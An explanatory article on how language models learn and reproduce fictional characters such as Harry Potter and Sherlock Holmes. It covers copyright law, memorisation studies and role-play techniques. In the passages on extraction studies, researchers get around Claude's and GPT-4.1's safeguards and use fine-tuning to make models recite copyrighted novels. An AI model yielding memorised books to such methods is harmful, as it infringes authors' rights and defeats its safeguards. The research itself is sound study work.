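# When Language Models Copy Fictional Characters

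## Characters, copying and copyright: the basic terms

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can copy a novel's text or its characters. If a user types in the opening lines of a page from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* (1997) and asks for the rest, the model may print the page much as J. K. Rowling wrote it. If the user asks instead for a new story about a boy wizard going back to school after the summer, the model may write a new scene that shares no sentence with the books. Readers would still recognize Harry from the scar, the murdered parents, the red-haired friend and the teacher who hates him because of his father.

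*COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024), a test of how much language models reproduce from novels, covers two kinds of copying. *Literal copying*, as in the recited page, repeats the wording of a source exactly or nearly so. *Non-literal copying*, as in the new scene, puts a source's characters, events or structure into different words. Either can infringe copyright, but non-literal copying is much harder for both judges and computers to assess.

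### How a language model writes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and less to anything else. To turn predictions into writing, a program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Everything a chatbot writes comes out this way, stories included. (Strictly, the units are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.)

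The probabilities come from *training*. A model is a neural network, a long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Developers then run huge amounts of text through the network. At every token, an automatic procedure compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the example of a Jane Austen sentence that begins "There are few people in England", which makes "people" more likely after "There are few" when the network trains on it. Training on a sentence from a Lemony Snicket novel that begins "There are few sights" makes "sights" more likely there and "people" less likely. Over many books and web pages, these adjustments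 leave the network with general patterns of English, facts, and, to an extent that experts dispute, particular passages that it can output whole. After this broad *pretraining*, developers usually add a shorter round of training on questions and instructions paired with good answers, so that the model responds to a request instead of just continuing the text.

A *prompt* is the text that a user gives the model to work from. Because the model predicts from all the preceding text, the prompt affects every word that follows. If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" becomes a probable next word, and once "Charles" is there, "Darwin" becomes even more probable. Character names have a similar effect in fiction. Including "Sherlock Holmes" in a prompt makes "Watson" and "Baker Street" much more likely than they would be in other detective stories, even if the prompt contains no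 passage from Conan Doyle.

### What copyright protects

Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right, for a limited term, to copy it, adapt it, distribute it, and show or perform it in public. A work is original if its author did not take the material from someone else and put in at least a small amount of creativity. These are the American rules, and some details differ in other countries.

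The most important limit on copyright in characters is that it protects *expression*, the particular form an author gives to a work, but not the *ideas* in it. Under the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright*, an idea, concept or principle is not protected just because it appears in a protected work. Duan and Bamberger's *It's a Prop!*, a law article on what counts as a character, classifies general story arcs, literary tropes and common catchphrases as ideas. So anyone may write about an orphan who learns that he is a wizard, but publishing Rowling's chapters requires her permission.

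If expression meant only the exact words, someone could copy a book by rewording every sentence. Judge Learned Hand gave that reason for protecting more than the literal text in a 1930 opinion that Chen and colleagues describe as still universally followed: "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Hand also saw that it is hard to say how far protection should reach, because any story can be described in less and less detail. Without its wording, Rowling's first book is a long sequence of scenes. Without most of the scenes, it is the story of a boy who goes to a school for wizards, where he stops his parents' murderer from stealing a magic stone. With even less detail, it is about a child with hidden powers and an enemy, which describes a good part of all fantasy fiction. The sentences are expression and the bare formula is an idea. Protection stops somewhere between them,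 and Hand offered no rule for finding where.

Two of the owner's rights are relevant to what a model writes. *Reproduction* means copying the work or a substantial protected part of it, and for Hand's reason the copy need not be word for word. A *derivative work*, as Congress defined it in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, is one "based upon one or more preexisting works", such as a translation, a dramatisation or a film version. A new adventure for an existing hero fits that description, and its writer normally needs the owner's permission. The U.S. Copyright Office, following a line of appeals court decisions, takes the view that a derivative work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the original, so inspiration alone does not infringe. The Office also concluded that outputs closely resembling existing works or characters probably infringe the reproduction right, and also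 the derivative work right if they adapt the original. The copied characters it considered were pictures, including Snoopy, and it is less clear how far its conclusion applies to characters that exist only in words.

A copyright plaintiff in the United States has to prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original expression. This wording comes from *17.5 Copyright Infringement—Elements—Ownership and Copying*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Because few plaintiffs can produce a witness to the copying, the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity* allows them to prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had *access* to the work and that the two works are *substantially similar*.

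Access means a reasonable opportunity to read the earlier work before making the later one. As Duan and Bamberger note, courts generally presume access to a well-known published book, so the dispute is usually about similarity. Courts word the similarity test in different ways, but they compare only the original elements of the earlier work, and a resemblance in ideas does not count, however strong. If two works are so strikingly alike that coincidence cannot explain it, the plaintiff does not need separate proof of access.

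The defendant can still argue that the later work was created independently. This is a complete defence, because copyright forbids copying, not resemblance. If two novelists each invent the same one-eyed lighthouse keeper, neither infringes the other's copyright. The defence looks weak for a model whose training data included the novel. Even so, some copying is lawful under the doctrine of *fair use*, in which judges weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

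Plagiarism, unlike copyright infringement, is a failure to give credit. Chen and colleagues point out that either can occur without the other. A person who paraphrases someone's facts without credit may be plagiarizing without infringing copyright, while a person who reprints long passages may be infringing even with full credit. Putting "after J. K. Rowling" at the head of a generated story therefore doesn't determine whether the story infringes copyright.

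### The parts of a character

A character is made up of several elements, some of which copyright law treats as ideas and others as expression. *Protecting Characters through Copyright Law* (Niro, 1992) lists name, physical appearance, attributes, mannerisms, speech, habits, attire, setting, general personality and dealings with other characters. In written fiction, these are mostly conveyed as a name, traits, a backstory, relationships, a voice and sometimes a catchphrase, a short phrase that audiences associate with one character, such as James Bond's "shaken, not stirred".

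Copyright does not protect names or catchphrases. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* lists both as too short to contain enough authorship. (Trademark law, which protects the signs that buyers use to recognise a seller's goods, may still restrict commercial use of them.) A story about a stamp-collecting librarian called Harry Potter takes only the name from Rowling. Giving the boy wizard in the generated scene a new name, with no other changes, hardly makes him less of a copy. Using the original name is clear evidence, though, that the writer has encountered the character or heard of him.

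Traits such as courage, vanity, poor eyesight or a taste for the violin are ideas when they stand alone or in a short list, but a character developed over a whole play is expression. Hand, in an example Niro quotes at length, supposed that Shakespeare's *Twelfth Night* was still in copyright. A later playwright could freely write a vain steward who falls in love with his mistress, because that is only the idea of Malvolio, but one who imitated Malvolio closely enough might infringe.

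As with plot, the case for protecting a character's backstory and relationships grows stronger as they become more detailed. An orphan with unkind relatives is a stock element, meaning a trait or scene that is common in a genre and that nobody owns. An orphan with a lightning-shaped scar, left by the rebounding curse of the wizard who killed his parents, is much more specific, as is a teacher who torments the boy because he hated the boy's father and loved his mother. The legal scholar Zechariah Chafee, whom Chen and colleagues cite, described the protected "pattern" of a story as this kind of material, the sequence of events and how the characters' relationships develop.

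Voice is the hardest part of a character to classify as idea or expression. Voice here means a character's way of speaking on the page, including word choice and sentence structure. The lines an author wrote for a character are expression, while a description such as "speaks in short, sarcastic sentences" is an idea. A newly generated line in the same manner falls between the two because it follows the author's pattern without using her words. Chen and colleagues say that non-literal copying of an author's style can infringe, but the two decisions they cite concerned an illustrated book and a *Star Trek* film, which had much more than style to compare. Copyright probably doesn't protect voice alone, but voice adds to the resemblance when a character is already recognisable.

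A combination of unprotected parts can itself be protected. For example, the Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* includes the Supreme Court's remark that facts cannot be copyrighted, though compilations of facts generally can. Protection for a character depends largely on what lawyers call *delineation*, meaning how fully and consistently the author has drawn the figure. According to Niro, a highly delineated character is expression and no longer a mere idea. Hand wrote that the less developed a character is, the less of it an author can own. Judges have since worded the test in several ways and do not agree on it. Even a thinly drawn character can matter in court, because a judge who compares two whole stories considers the characters along with the plot, setting and dialogue.

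### "A character like X"

A user asked a language model for a story about a boy wizard, without asking for Harry Potter. The request contained only ideas, and the model added Harry's scar. When does writing "a character like X" become copying X, and can a machine detect it?

Cohen (2026), a computer scientist, tries to define in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* when a model's user is safe from copying by accident. For any work *w*, Cohen writes ideas(*w*) for the unprotected ideas in it and SubSim(*w*) for the set of all works substantially similar to it. A user who describes a type of hero gives the model some part of ideas(*w*). The trouble starts if the output is in SubSim(*w*). Cohen takes both functions as given rather than computing them, and a reader may take SubSim(*w*) to be whatever a typical judge or jury would find similar. That is a sensible choice for proving theorems, but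 it doesn't resolve the difficulty of deciding which works are substantially similar. Cohen also acknowledges that a user has no feasible, general way to determine with confidence whether a given output infringes.

A program can detect literal copying by lining up a model's output with the novel and counting the words they share. This doesn't work for a new scene about an existing character, because there is no matching text. The program would have to recognise the character without relying on the name, set aside whatever belongs to the genre, and then judge how much of the rest is the author's. Researchers can check whether it recognises the character by comparing its answers with those of human readers, who mostly agree on whether a boy is Harry Potter. They have no such check for the line between idea and expression, because judges draw it case by case, and at best a program can predict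 where a court would draw it.

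## How a language model learns a fictional character

A language model learns the character Harry Potter from both Rowling's novels and a far larger body of writing about them by other people. Developers seldom publish a full list of their training data, so most of the evidence about either kind of text is indirect.

Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books to train Claude. Liu and colleagues also looked for signs that other companies had used whole books. They got three commercial models to reproduce long passages from 81 copyrighted books and searched for the longest ones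 in two huge collections of web pages. About 90% of the passages over 150 words had no exact match. When the search ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% had no match, so the web could have supplied most of them in pieces. Still, 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated library, and scattered excerpts are a poor explanation for hundreds of consecutive words.

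To see where text from novels appears online, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, searched the web for ten-word strings from random passages. Strings from copyrighted novels turned up most often on the Internet Archive and the paper-sharing site Academia.edu, followed by Goodreads, where readers collect favourite quotations, and study sites such as Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts. Google returned an average of 3,074 results per string from the first Harry Potter book and 41 per string from *A Game of Thrones*.

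Those searches could find only quotations, and much of the writing about a famous character contains none. Fan wikis list a character's relatives, injuries and enemies. Reviews retell the plot, scripts give the character new dialogue, and fan fiction invents new adventures. Fan fiction can also reach a model as a book. E. L. James first published *Fifty Shades of Grey* on a fan fiction site, and Chang and colleagues found the novel in BookCorpus, a collection that Google used to train its early model BERT.

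### Why the character outlasts the sentences

A sentence from the middle of a novel pushes a model's weights towards one exact sequence of words, and only when that sentence appears in the training data. The fact that Harry has a scar shaped like a bolt of lightning appears in thousands of texts, in different words each time. The effects of those texts overlap because "Harry", "scar" and "lightning" are close together in all of them, so the model learns a strong association between the words even if it learns no single wording well.

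A model reproduces a passage only if it picks the right token every time, so the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a passage of 50 tokens (about 38 words), each with a probability of 90%. The probability of the whole passage is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. But a new story can mention the scar in any wording, so the probabilities of the different wordings add up. If there are a thousand possible sentences, each with a probability of one in two thousand, the story has a 50% chance of containing one of them.

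Widely quoted lines are an exception, because their exact wording is repeated too. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could reproduce only four short stretches, all famous quotations, including a passage from the King James Bible and one from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

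### The Snoopy problem

In 2023 the legal scholar Matthew Sag argued that this way of learning makes characters an unusual copyright risk. He was writing mainly about image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Coffee cups help explain his argument. If the training data contained a single picture of a coffee cup, the model would in effect store a compressed version of that picture. With thousands of pictures, it retains what the cups have in common, such as the round shape, the handle and the dark liquid. A new picture made from those features is unlikely to resemble any one photograph closely enough to infringe.

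Sag supported this with an experiment by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and others. They took 350,000 of the most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each. Of the 175 million pictures generated, 109 were near copies.

With Snoopy, the same process has the opposite result. The training data contain many different pictures labelled "Snoopy". The model discards what is peculiar to each one and keeps what they share, which is the character that copyright protects in all of Charles Schulz's drawings. In Sag's view, the law increases the risk further, because a plaintiff needs less similarity to win a case about a character than one about a single picture. Sag called this the Snoopy problem: the more abstractly the law protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it. Sag's own trials fitted this theory, as neither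 generator came close to a 1936 painting by Salvador Dalí, but both readily drew Snoopy on his red doghouse and a winking Mickey Mouse.

A single drawing shows nearly everything that makes Snoopy recognisable, whereas a novel describes Harry's features a few at a time over hundreds of pages, without captions. The character's name has to serve as the caption, since it appears near most of the details. If Sag's argument holds for text, a model should seldom be able to reproduce a whole novel, but it should connect famous characters with their scenes and be able to write them in new words.

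### Guessing the missing name

In 2023, Chang and colleagues tested the connection between names and scenes in the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available then. For their test, the *name cloze*, they chose passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one person's name and no other names, hid the name, and asked the model to fill it in. In one passage, from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator curses somebody for not giving her a short biography of the man she is about to interview. GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate".

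They used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%. One of the researchers tried the test with nothing but the passages to go on and got every answer wrong. GPT-4 did far better on some famous books:

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
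| *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* | 72% | 11% |
| *The Hound of the Baskervilles* | 59% | 13% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 51% | 20% |

GPT-4 scored much lower on most books. It averaged 24% on classics from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but about 3% on mysteries and romances and 2% on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States.

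GPT-4 was more accurate on books with more copies on the web. For books from before 1928, the rank correlation between its score and the number of search results was between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on where the researchers searched (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). For later books it was 0.21 to 0.41. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity raises both its score and its number of search results, since widely read books have more copies in libraries and training sets and are quoted more often.

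A correct answer on the name cloze could come from remembering the exact sentence or from associating the situation with the character, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. The wrong answers are more informative about characters. When the models failed on a passage, they were more likely to supply a name from a book they had memorised than from one they had not. They were putting characters from famous books into other people's stories, much as a model can include Harry's scar when the prompt asked only for a story about a boy wizard.

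### Which novels models can recite

Sag's other premise, that models seldom memorise individual works, has held up less well for very famous novels. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if a model, given the 50 tokens before it, had at least a 0.1% probability of generating it exactly. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and practically all of *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

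Commercial models have safeguards against this, but they work unevenly. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 first, and GPT-4.1 still refused to continue after chapter one, so its low figure is weak evidence of how much it had memorised. Most attempts across all the copyrighted books they tried recovered 10% or less.

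Refusals and paraphrases can hide a lot of memorised text. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o plot summaries of scenes from the 81 books and asked for the full text, its output never matched more than 26 words in a row. After they fine-tuned it on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced passages by more than 30 other authors, some of them hundreds of words long. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. This suggests that the other authors' books were already in the weights and that fine-tuning only made them easier to extract. The models tended to reproduce more of the popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and the share of it reproduced.

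So a text model can memorise a single famous work far more thoroughly than Carlini's experiment suggests. But average memorisation is low. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3.

For characters, the most telling result is a failed extraction. GPT-4.1 reproduced 0% of *A Game of Thrones* by Ahmed and colleagues' measure. Yet when they had it continue from the novel's opening, it wrote about Ser Waymar of the Night's Watch, sword raised in a snowy wood, fighting the pale creatures called the Others while his companion Will looks on helplessly. The scene is George R. R. Martin's and the sentences are new. The researchers searched the novel for parts of the passage to make sure. They noticed the same pattern with all four models: text that did not count as extraction often kept a book's plot, themes and names. They did not measure how often, and the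 model had the novel's first lines to work from. (Chen and colleagues designed CopyBench to count cases of this kind.)

A low score for literal copying is therefore no evidence that a model has not learned the character. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the law in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, arguing that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement.

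The Snoopy problem carries over to text, but with a weaker legal consequence. A single generated picture of Snoopy can be enough to infringe, while a single generated paragraph may contain only a famous name, which copyright doesn't protect, and a trait or two. The rest of the character appears as the story gets longer.

### What researchers see inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, to find out how it represents things. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to play 275 roles, including a bard, a ghost, a consultant and a reviewer, and averaged the activations for each role. The averages varied mainly along one line, with fantastical figures at one end and roles close to the models' usual helpful manner at the other. The order of the roles along this line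 was nearly the same in all three models.

One of the three, Google's Gemma 2, is also available in a version without chat training. The main lines of variation were almost identical in the two versions, which suggests that a model acquires its range of characters from pretraining on books and web pages. The test was not fully independent, though, because Lu and colleagues had the earlier version process answers that the chat version had written.

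A model's internal activity differs between playing a character and narrating one. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared the two in *Many Are My Names* (2026), using a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 4B. They broke its activations down into *features*, recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept or tone. When they told the model that it was a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy, it kept many of the features of its ordinary assistant manner and added others related to the role, such as features for animals or teaching. When it wrote a story about a character, the features that bring out the assistant were absent from the middle and later stages of processing.

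A model also has to keep track of characters within a story. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote simple stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They found that the model links each character to an object and its state, then retrieves that link when asked what the character believes. Novels seem to help models learn this kind of tracking. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two versions of BERT, each trained on 2 billion words, and found that training on fiction improved the model's ability to follow a person's identity through a text.

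The characters in these interpretability studies were generic types or made up for the research, so the results don't show how a model represents Harry Potter or Sherlock Holmes. In recall experiments on published books, Liu and colleagues found that a summary of one scene often led a model to reproduce exact text from a different scene with a similar meaning. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts from across the book produced the same excerpt. A model seems to retrieve stored text by its events and subject, and a character's name and situation would be natural cues.

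### "Elementary, my dear Watson"

Training merges everything written under a character's name, so a model learns a composite character, and parts of it may not come from the author. For example, many people who have never read a Sherlock Holmes story can quote "Elementary, my dear Watson", but the line appears in none of Conan Doyle's sixty Holmes stories. The closest he came was in "The Crooked Man" (1893), where Holmes calls his friend "my dear Watson" and a little later answers a compliment with "Elementary". Other writers combined the two. P. G. Wodehouse gave the complete phrase to a joking character in *Psmith, Journalist* (1915), and it closes the 1929 film *The Return of Sherlock Holmes*.

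Conan Doyle mentions Sherlock Holmes wearing a travelling cap with ear flaps, but the deerstalker most people picture comes from Sidney Paget's magazine illustrations.

Film scripts and quiz pages repeat the famous line so often that a model trained on the whole web is likely to have Holmes say it, while one trained only on Conan Doyle would be unlikely to. For the same reason, if a developer deleted every copy of the stories, most of the material about Holmes would remain in the training data.

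Harry Potter is a composite too. Rowling gave him green eyes, but Daniel Radcliffe, who played him in the films, has blue eyes. A model's training data probably include both, and if the model writes a story in which Harry has blue eyes, nothing in the story shows that the detail came from the films.

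## How a model is made to speak as a character

A model trained on thousands of texts about Sherlock Holmes doesn't talk like him until something in its input prompts it to. Even an ordinary chatbot's polite manner is partly a role. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the developer puts a hidden text before the user's first message. This text introduces a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue, and the model continues in the same way. If the hidden text is about Holmes instead, the model continues as Holmes. Developers call such a text a *persona prompt*.

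Li, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *ChatHaruhi*, set out what determines a reply in character. (They named their system after Haruhi Suzumiya, the heroine of a Japanese anime series.) In their formula, the reply is the text *a* that maximises

P(*a* | *s*, *D*, *q*, *H*, Θ)

where *s* is the instructions about the character, *D* is a selection of the character's original dialogue, *q* is the user's latest message, *H* is the chat so far and Θ is the model's weights. A developer can give a bare name and leave the rest to Θ, write a fuller *s* and add *D*, or change Θ by fine-tuning the model.

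### A bare name

Li and colleagues quote a type of prompt that people used with ChatGPT in 2023. It told the model to act like a given character from a given series, use that character's tone, manner and vocabulary, and know everything the character knows. The user fills in only the names of the character and the series, and the voice, backstory and relationships come from the model's weights. The prompt contains none of the character's lines, so any wording from the series that appears in the replies, such as a famous quotation, is text the model memorised in training.

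This method fails when the training data contain little about the character. Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT knew something about Haruhi but little about Li Yunlong, a commander in the Chinese war drama *Drawing Sword*. *HonkaiChat* (2025) describes a harder case, the game character March 7th, who was so new that the developers had to create dialogue for her. Li and colleagues also complained that ChatGPT's own style showed through the character's and that telling a model to know everything does little to stop it from making things up.

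A name also doesn't specify which part of the story the character is in. Harry Potter at eleven doesn't know everything he knows at seventeen. *ArcANE* (2026) tests models on 25 characters from five books, including *Harry Potter*. It compares prompts that give only the character's identity and the current chapter with prompts that add chapter summaries, passages from the book or an account of how the character has changed so far.

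### Traits, sample lines and script passages

In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) wrote fuller prompts for 100 characters, 95 from English-language scripts and five from Chinese ones. GPT-4 drafted a description and a list of catchphrases for each character, and the researchers checked them. For every question, a search program picked the five most relevant exchanges from the character's script. The researchers formatted these as earlier turns of the same chat, so the model only had to continue answering in the same way.

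GPT-4 then ranked the answers it had given with three versions of the prompt. Answers from the version with no sample dialogue ranked first 9.3% of the time. That rose to 29.8% when the prompt included sample dialogue in an ordinary block of instructions, and to 63.3% when the same kind of dialogue was laid out as a chat. The test covered only the five Chinese characters, and GPT-4 was ranking its own answers.

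ChatHaruhi relies even more on the script. It covers 32 characters from television, anime, games, films and novels, eight of them from *Harry Potter*. A program converts the user's message and every stored scene into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then adds the closest scenes to the prompt. With the ChatGPT model of the time, the prompt could include up to 1,500 tokens of script per reply, or more than 1,100 words. The prompt also tells the model to reuse original lines if the question relates to the story. Li and colleagues added this instruction because ChatGPT tended to avoid repeating text from its prompt. Literal copying is therefore deliberate, and the character's creator may have written much of what the user reads.

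Li and colleagues illustrated the effect of adding script passages to the prompt with Sheldon Cooper, the conceited physicist in *The Big Bang Theory*. When his friend Leonard asked what he thought of geography, the version without script passages gave a textbook definition and praised his mastery of the subject. With the passages, Sheldon dismissed national borders as arbitrary and excused himself because it was time for his regular Chinese takeaway. Li and colleagues wrote that tests showed an improvement over simpler prompts, but they gave no figures and said the measurements and user study were still in progress.

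### Fine-tuning on dialogue

In fine-tuning, the developer supplies hundreds or thousands of examples of a character talking, and training adjusts the weights until the model talks in a similar way. The model still draws on whatever it learned about the character in pretraining. The amount of wording taken from the source depends on who wrote the examples.

Li and colleagues collected 22,752 original dialogues from scripts, fan sites, television recordings and novels. They had larger models produce another 31,974 in character, then fine-tuned a small Chinese model, ChatGLM2-6B, on all of them. The artificial dialogues also contain source wording, because a model given a question close to one in the story tended to answer with the original line. In an early trial, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned chatbots made more things up.

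Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 168,093 examples, in English and Chinese, in the voices of their 100 characters. They then fine-tuned LLaMA, a small early version of Meta's Llama, on examples in English. In one, somebody asks Hannibal Lecter how many items there are in a list of three fruits. He answers "Three, my dear" and compliments the selection. The researchers compared each model's answers with reference answers by ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 for how far two texts share words in the same order. These are some of the scores for English-language characters:

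| Model | Speaking style | Knowledge of the character |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no fine-tuning | 12.9 | 25.5 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned on script dialogue | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned on the GPT-written examples | 32.9 | 38.1 |
| Character.AI, a commercial role-play service | 41.9 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4 with the full persona prompt | 57.6 | 32.3 |

Fine-tuning on the characters' actual lines made LLaMA worse. Wang and colleagues blamed noise in the scripts. The questions may also have mattered, because some involved tasks that film characters seldom do, such as counting the items in a list. The style scores also favour the artificial examples, because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers in the same way as those examples. A model scored highly by sounding like GPT-4's impression of Hannibal Lecter, which may differ from the Lecter of the films.

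The fine-tuned model could also play ten characters who were not in its training data, given only a description and some catchphrases. Its style score for them was 41.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary LLaMA, but its knowledge of them was no better than LLaMA's. So removing a character from the fine-tuning data doesn't prevent a model from imitating that character's voice if a user describes it.

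In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented scenes instead of original dialogue. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA for each of nine figures, including Hermione Granger and Lord Voldemort. They gave ChatGPT each figure's Wikipedia page and had it write scenes that might have happened, with speech and private thoughts. Hermione's scenes ran to 628,000 words. Fewer than 100 extra scenes per character trained the model to respond with confusion to questions from outside the character's world. After this training, the model playing Beethoven no longer wrote computer code on request.

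The models answered interview questions in character. GPT-3.5 rated them above two other models of the same size for personality, memory and consistency, and about level with ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 had also written the training scenes, so its ratings may be biased towards its own style. The Hermione model could have picked up Rowling's sentences only from Wikipedia or from passages that ChatGPT or LLaMA had already memorised.

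### Role-playing models since 2025

Later developers have used far more fiction. According to *ACTOR* (2026), CoSER, a 2025 project, took conversations from novels, along with each scene's setting and the characters' thoughts and actions. It covers 771 books and 17,966 characters, according to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026). In CoSER's tests, a model has to play a character in a particular scene, so its lines have to fit what the character wants at that moment as well as how the character talks.

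Many of the 2026 models also reason in character before they answer. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) reports tests of 24 models on six benchmarks, in which step-by-step reasoning could make role-play worse. Developers responded by training models to reason about the character in particular. In *ACTOR*, Du and colleagues started from dialogue in novels and reconstructed the thinking that might have led to it. They then used *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. In a single example from *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), a small model without such training received a full profile of an invented scientist and wrote a fluent reply that suited the scene but had little to do with her. After training, its reasoning referred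 to details of her profile.

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer can combine these methods. GameMind Lab, a games laboratory at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, started with 12 characters from a novel and 13 more designed to fit the novel's world. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, while a smaller model played users who made typing errors, changed the subject or refused to cooperate. The laboratory then fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on the conversations.

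The laboratory first tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA taught the model the format and how to follow a character profile, but very little about the novel's world, so the laboratory then trained all the weights. The resulting model can run on one consumer graphics card and has learned the novel's setting. Its prompt can therefore be shorter, and a search of the prompt would find less evidence of the novel.

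### Catchphrases and exaggeration

Articles, quizzes and jokes quote James Bond's "shaken, not stirred" far more often than he says it in the films, so a model associates the phrase with him more strongly than his dialogue justifies.

Persona prompts make the overuse of catchphrases worse because they list the phrases without saying how often the character uses each one. Wang and colleagues wanted replies to contain catchphrases, and gave the example of a pirate who says "matey" and "ahoy". They tested only single questions, where one "ahoy" per answer does no harm, but at that rate a conversation with fifty replies would contain fifty. Li and colleagues found that verbal tics written into the prompt also appeared in the output. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) describes a newer system that imitates social media influencers, in which a model automatically extracts word choices and catchphrases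 from the person's dialogue.

A chat can reinforce a character's habits, because a phrase in one reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next reply. *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (2024) reprints a chat in which a character called Ms. Evie sips her drink in five replies in a row. The paper treats such repetition as a way to keep a character consistent, while Kuaishou GameMind Lab treats it as a fault. The lab's reinforcement learning gives no reward to a reply if any sentence is too similar to one in the character's earlier replies. This rule also penalises real catchphrases, unless they are very short.

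Some repeated phrases come from the model, not the character. *DynSess* (2026), a method for scoring whole role-play sessions, deducts points if a character always starts with "chuckles lightly". *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) argues that a raw count is not enough to identify a tic unless it is compared with writing of a similar purpose. For a fictional character, the obvious comparison is the source. One could divide a phrase's rate in the generated dialogue by its rate in the original dialogue. "Elementary, my dear Watson" never appears in the original, so any use of it is excessive.

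Published counts of this kind for famous characters are hard to find. *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) offers the nearest comparison, between role-playing games generated by a model and games played by people. The model's characters kept closely to the backgrounds in its prompt. One, Grog, always spoke in broken English and called himself by name, as in "Grog love treasure!" The human players mostly gave short, plain answers to the game master. The model's characters were therefore exaggerated compared with people at a table, but those people speak more loosely than published characters do.

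*CoMPosT* (2023), a paper on language models' simulations of people, defines *caricature* as exaggerating a subject's defining characteristics in a way that makes the subject easier to identify. By that definition, a Holmes who mentions his violin in every reply would be a caricature, easier to recognise but less faithful to Conan Doyle's character.

### Chatbots on public platforms

On Character.AI, the service in the table above, anyone can build a character for other people to talk to. Lee and Joseph (2025) collected about 3 million of these characters between July 2024 and January 2025 for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. The creator writes a name, a short description that works as a subtitle, and a greeting, which is the character's first message. The user sees the greeting, and it also serves as a prompt for the model. The creator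 can add a longer description of up to 500 characters of text and a "definition" of up to 32,000, which can set out a backstory and a way of speaking.

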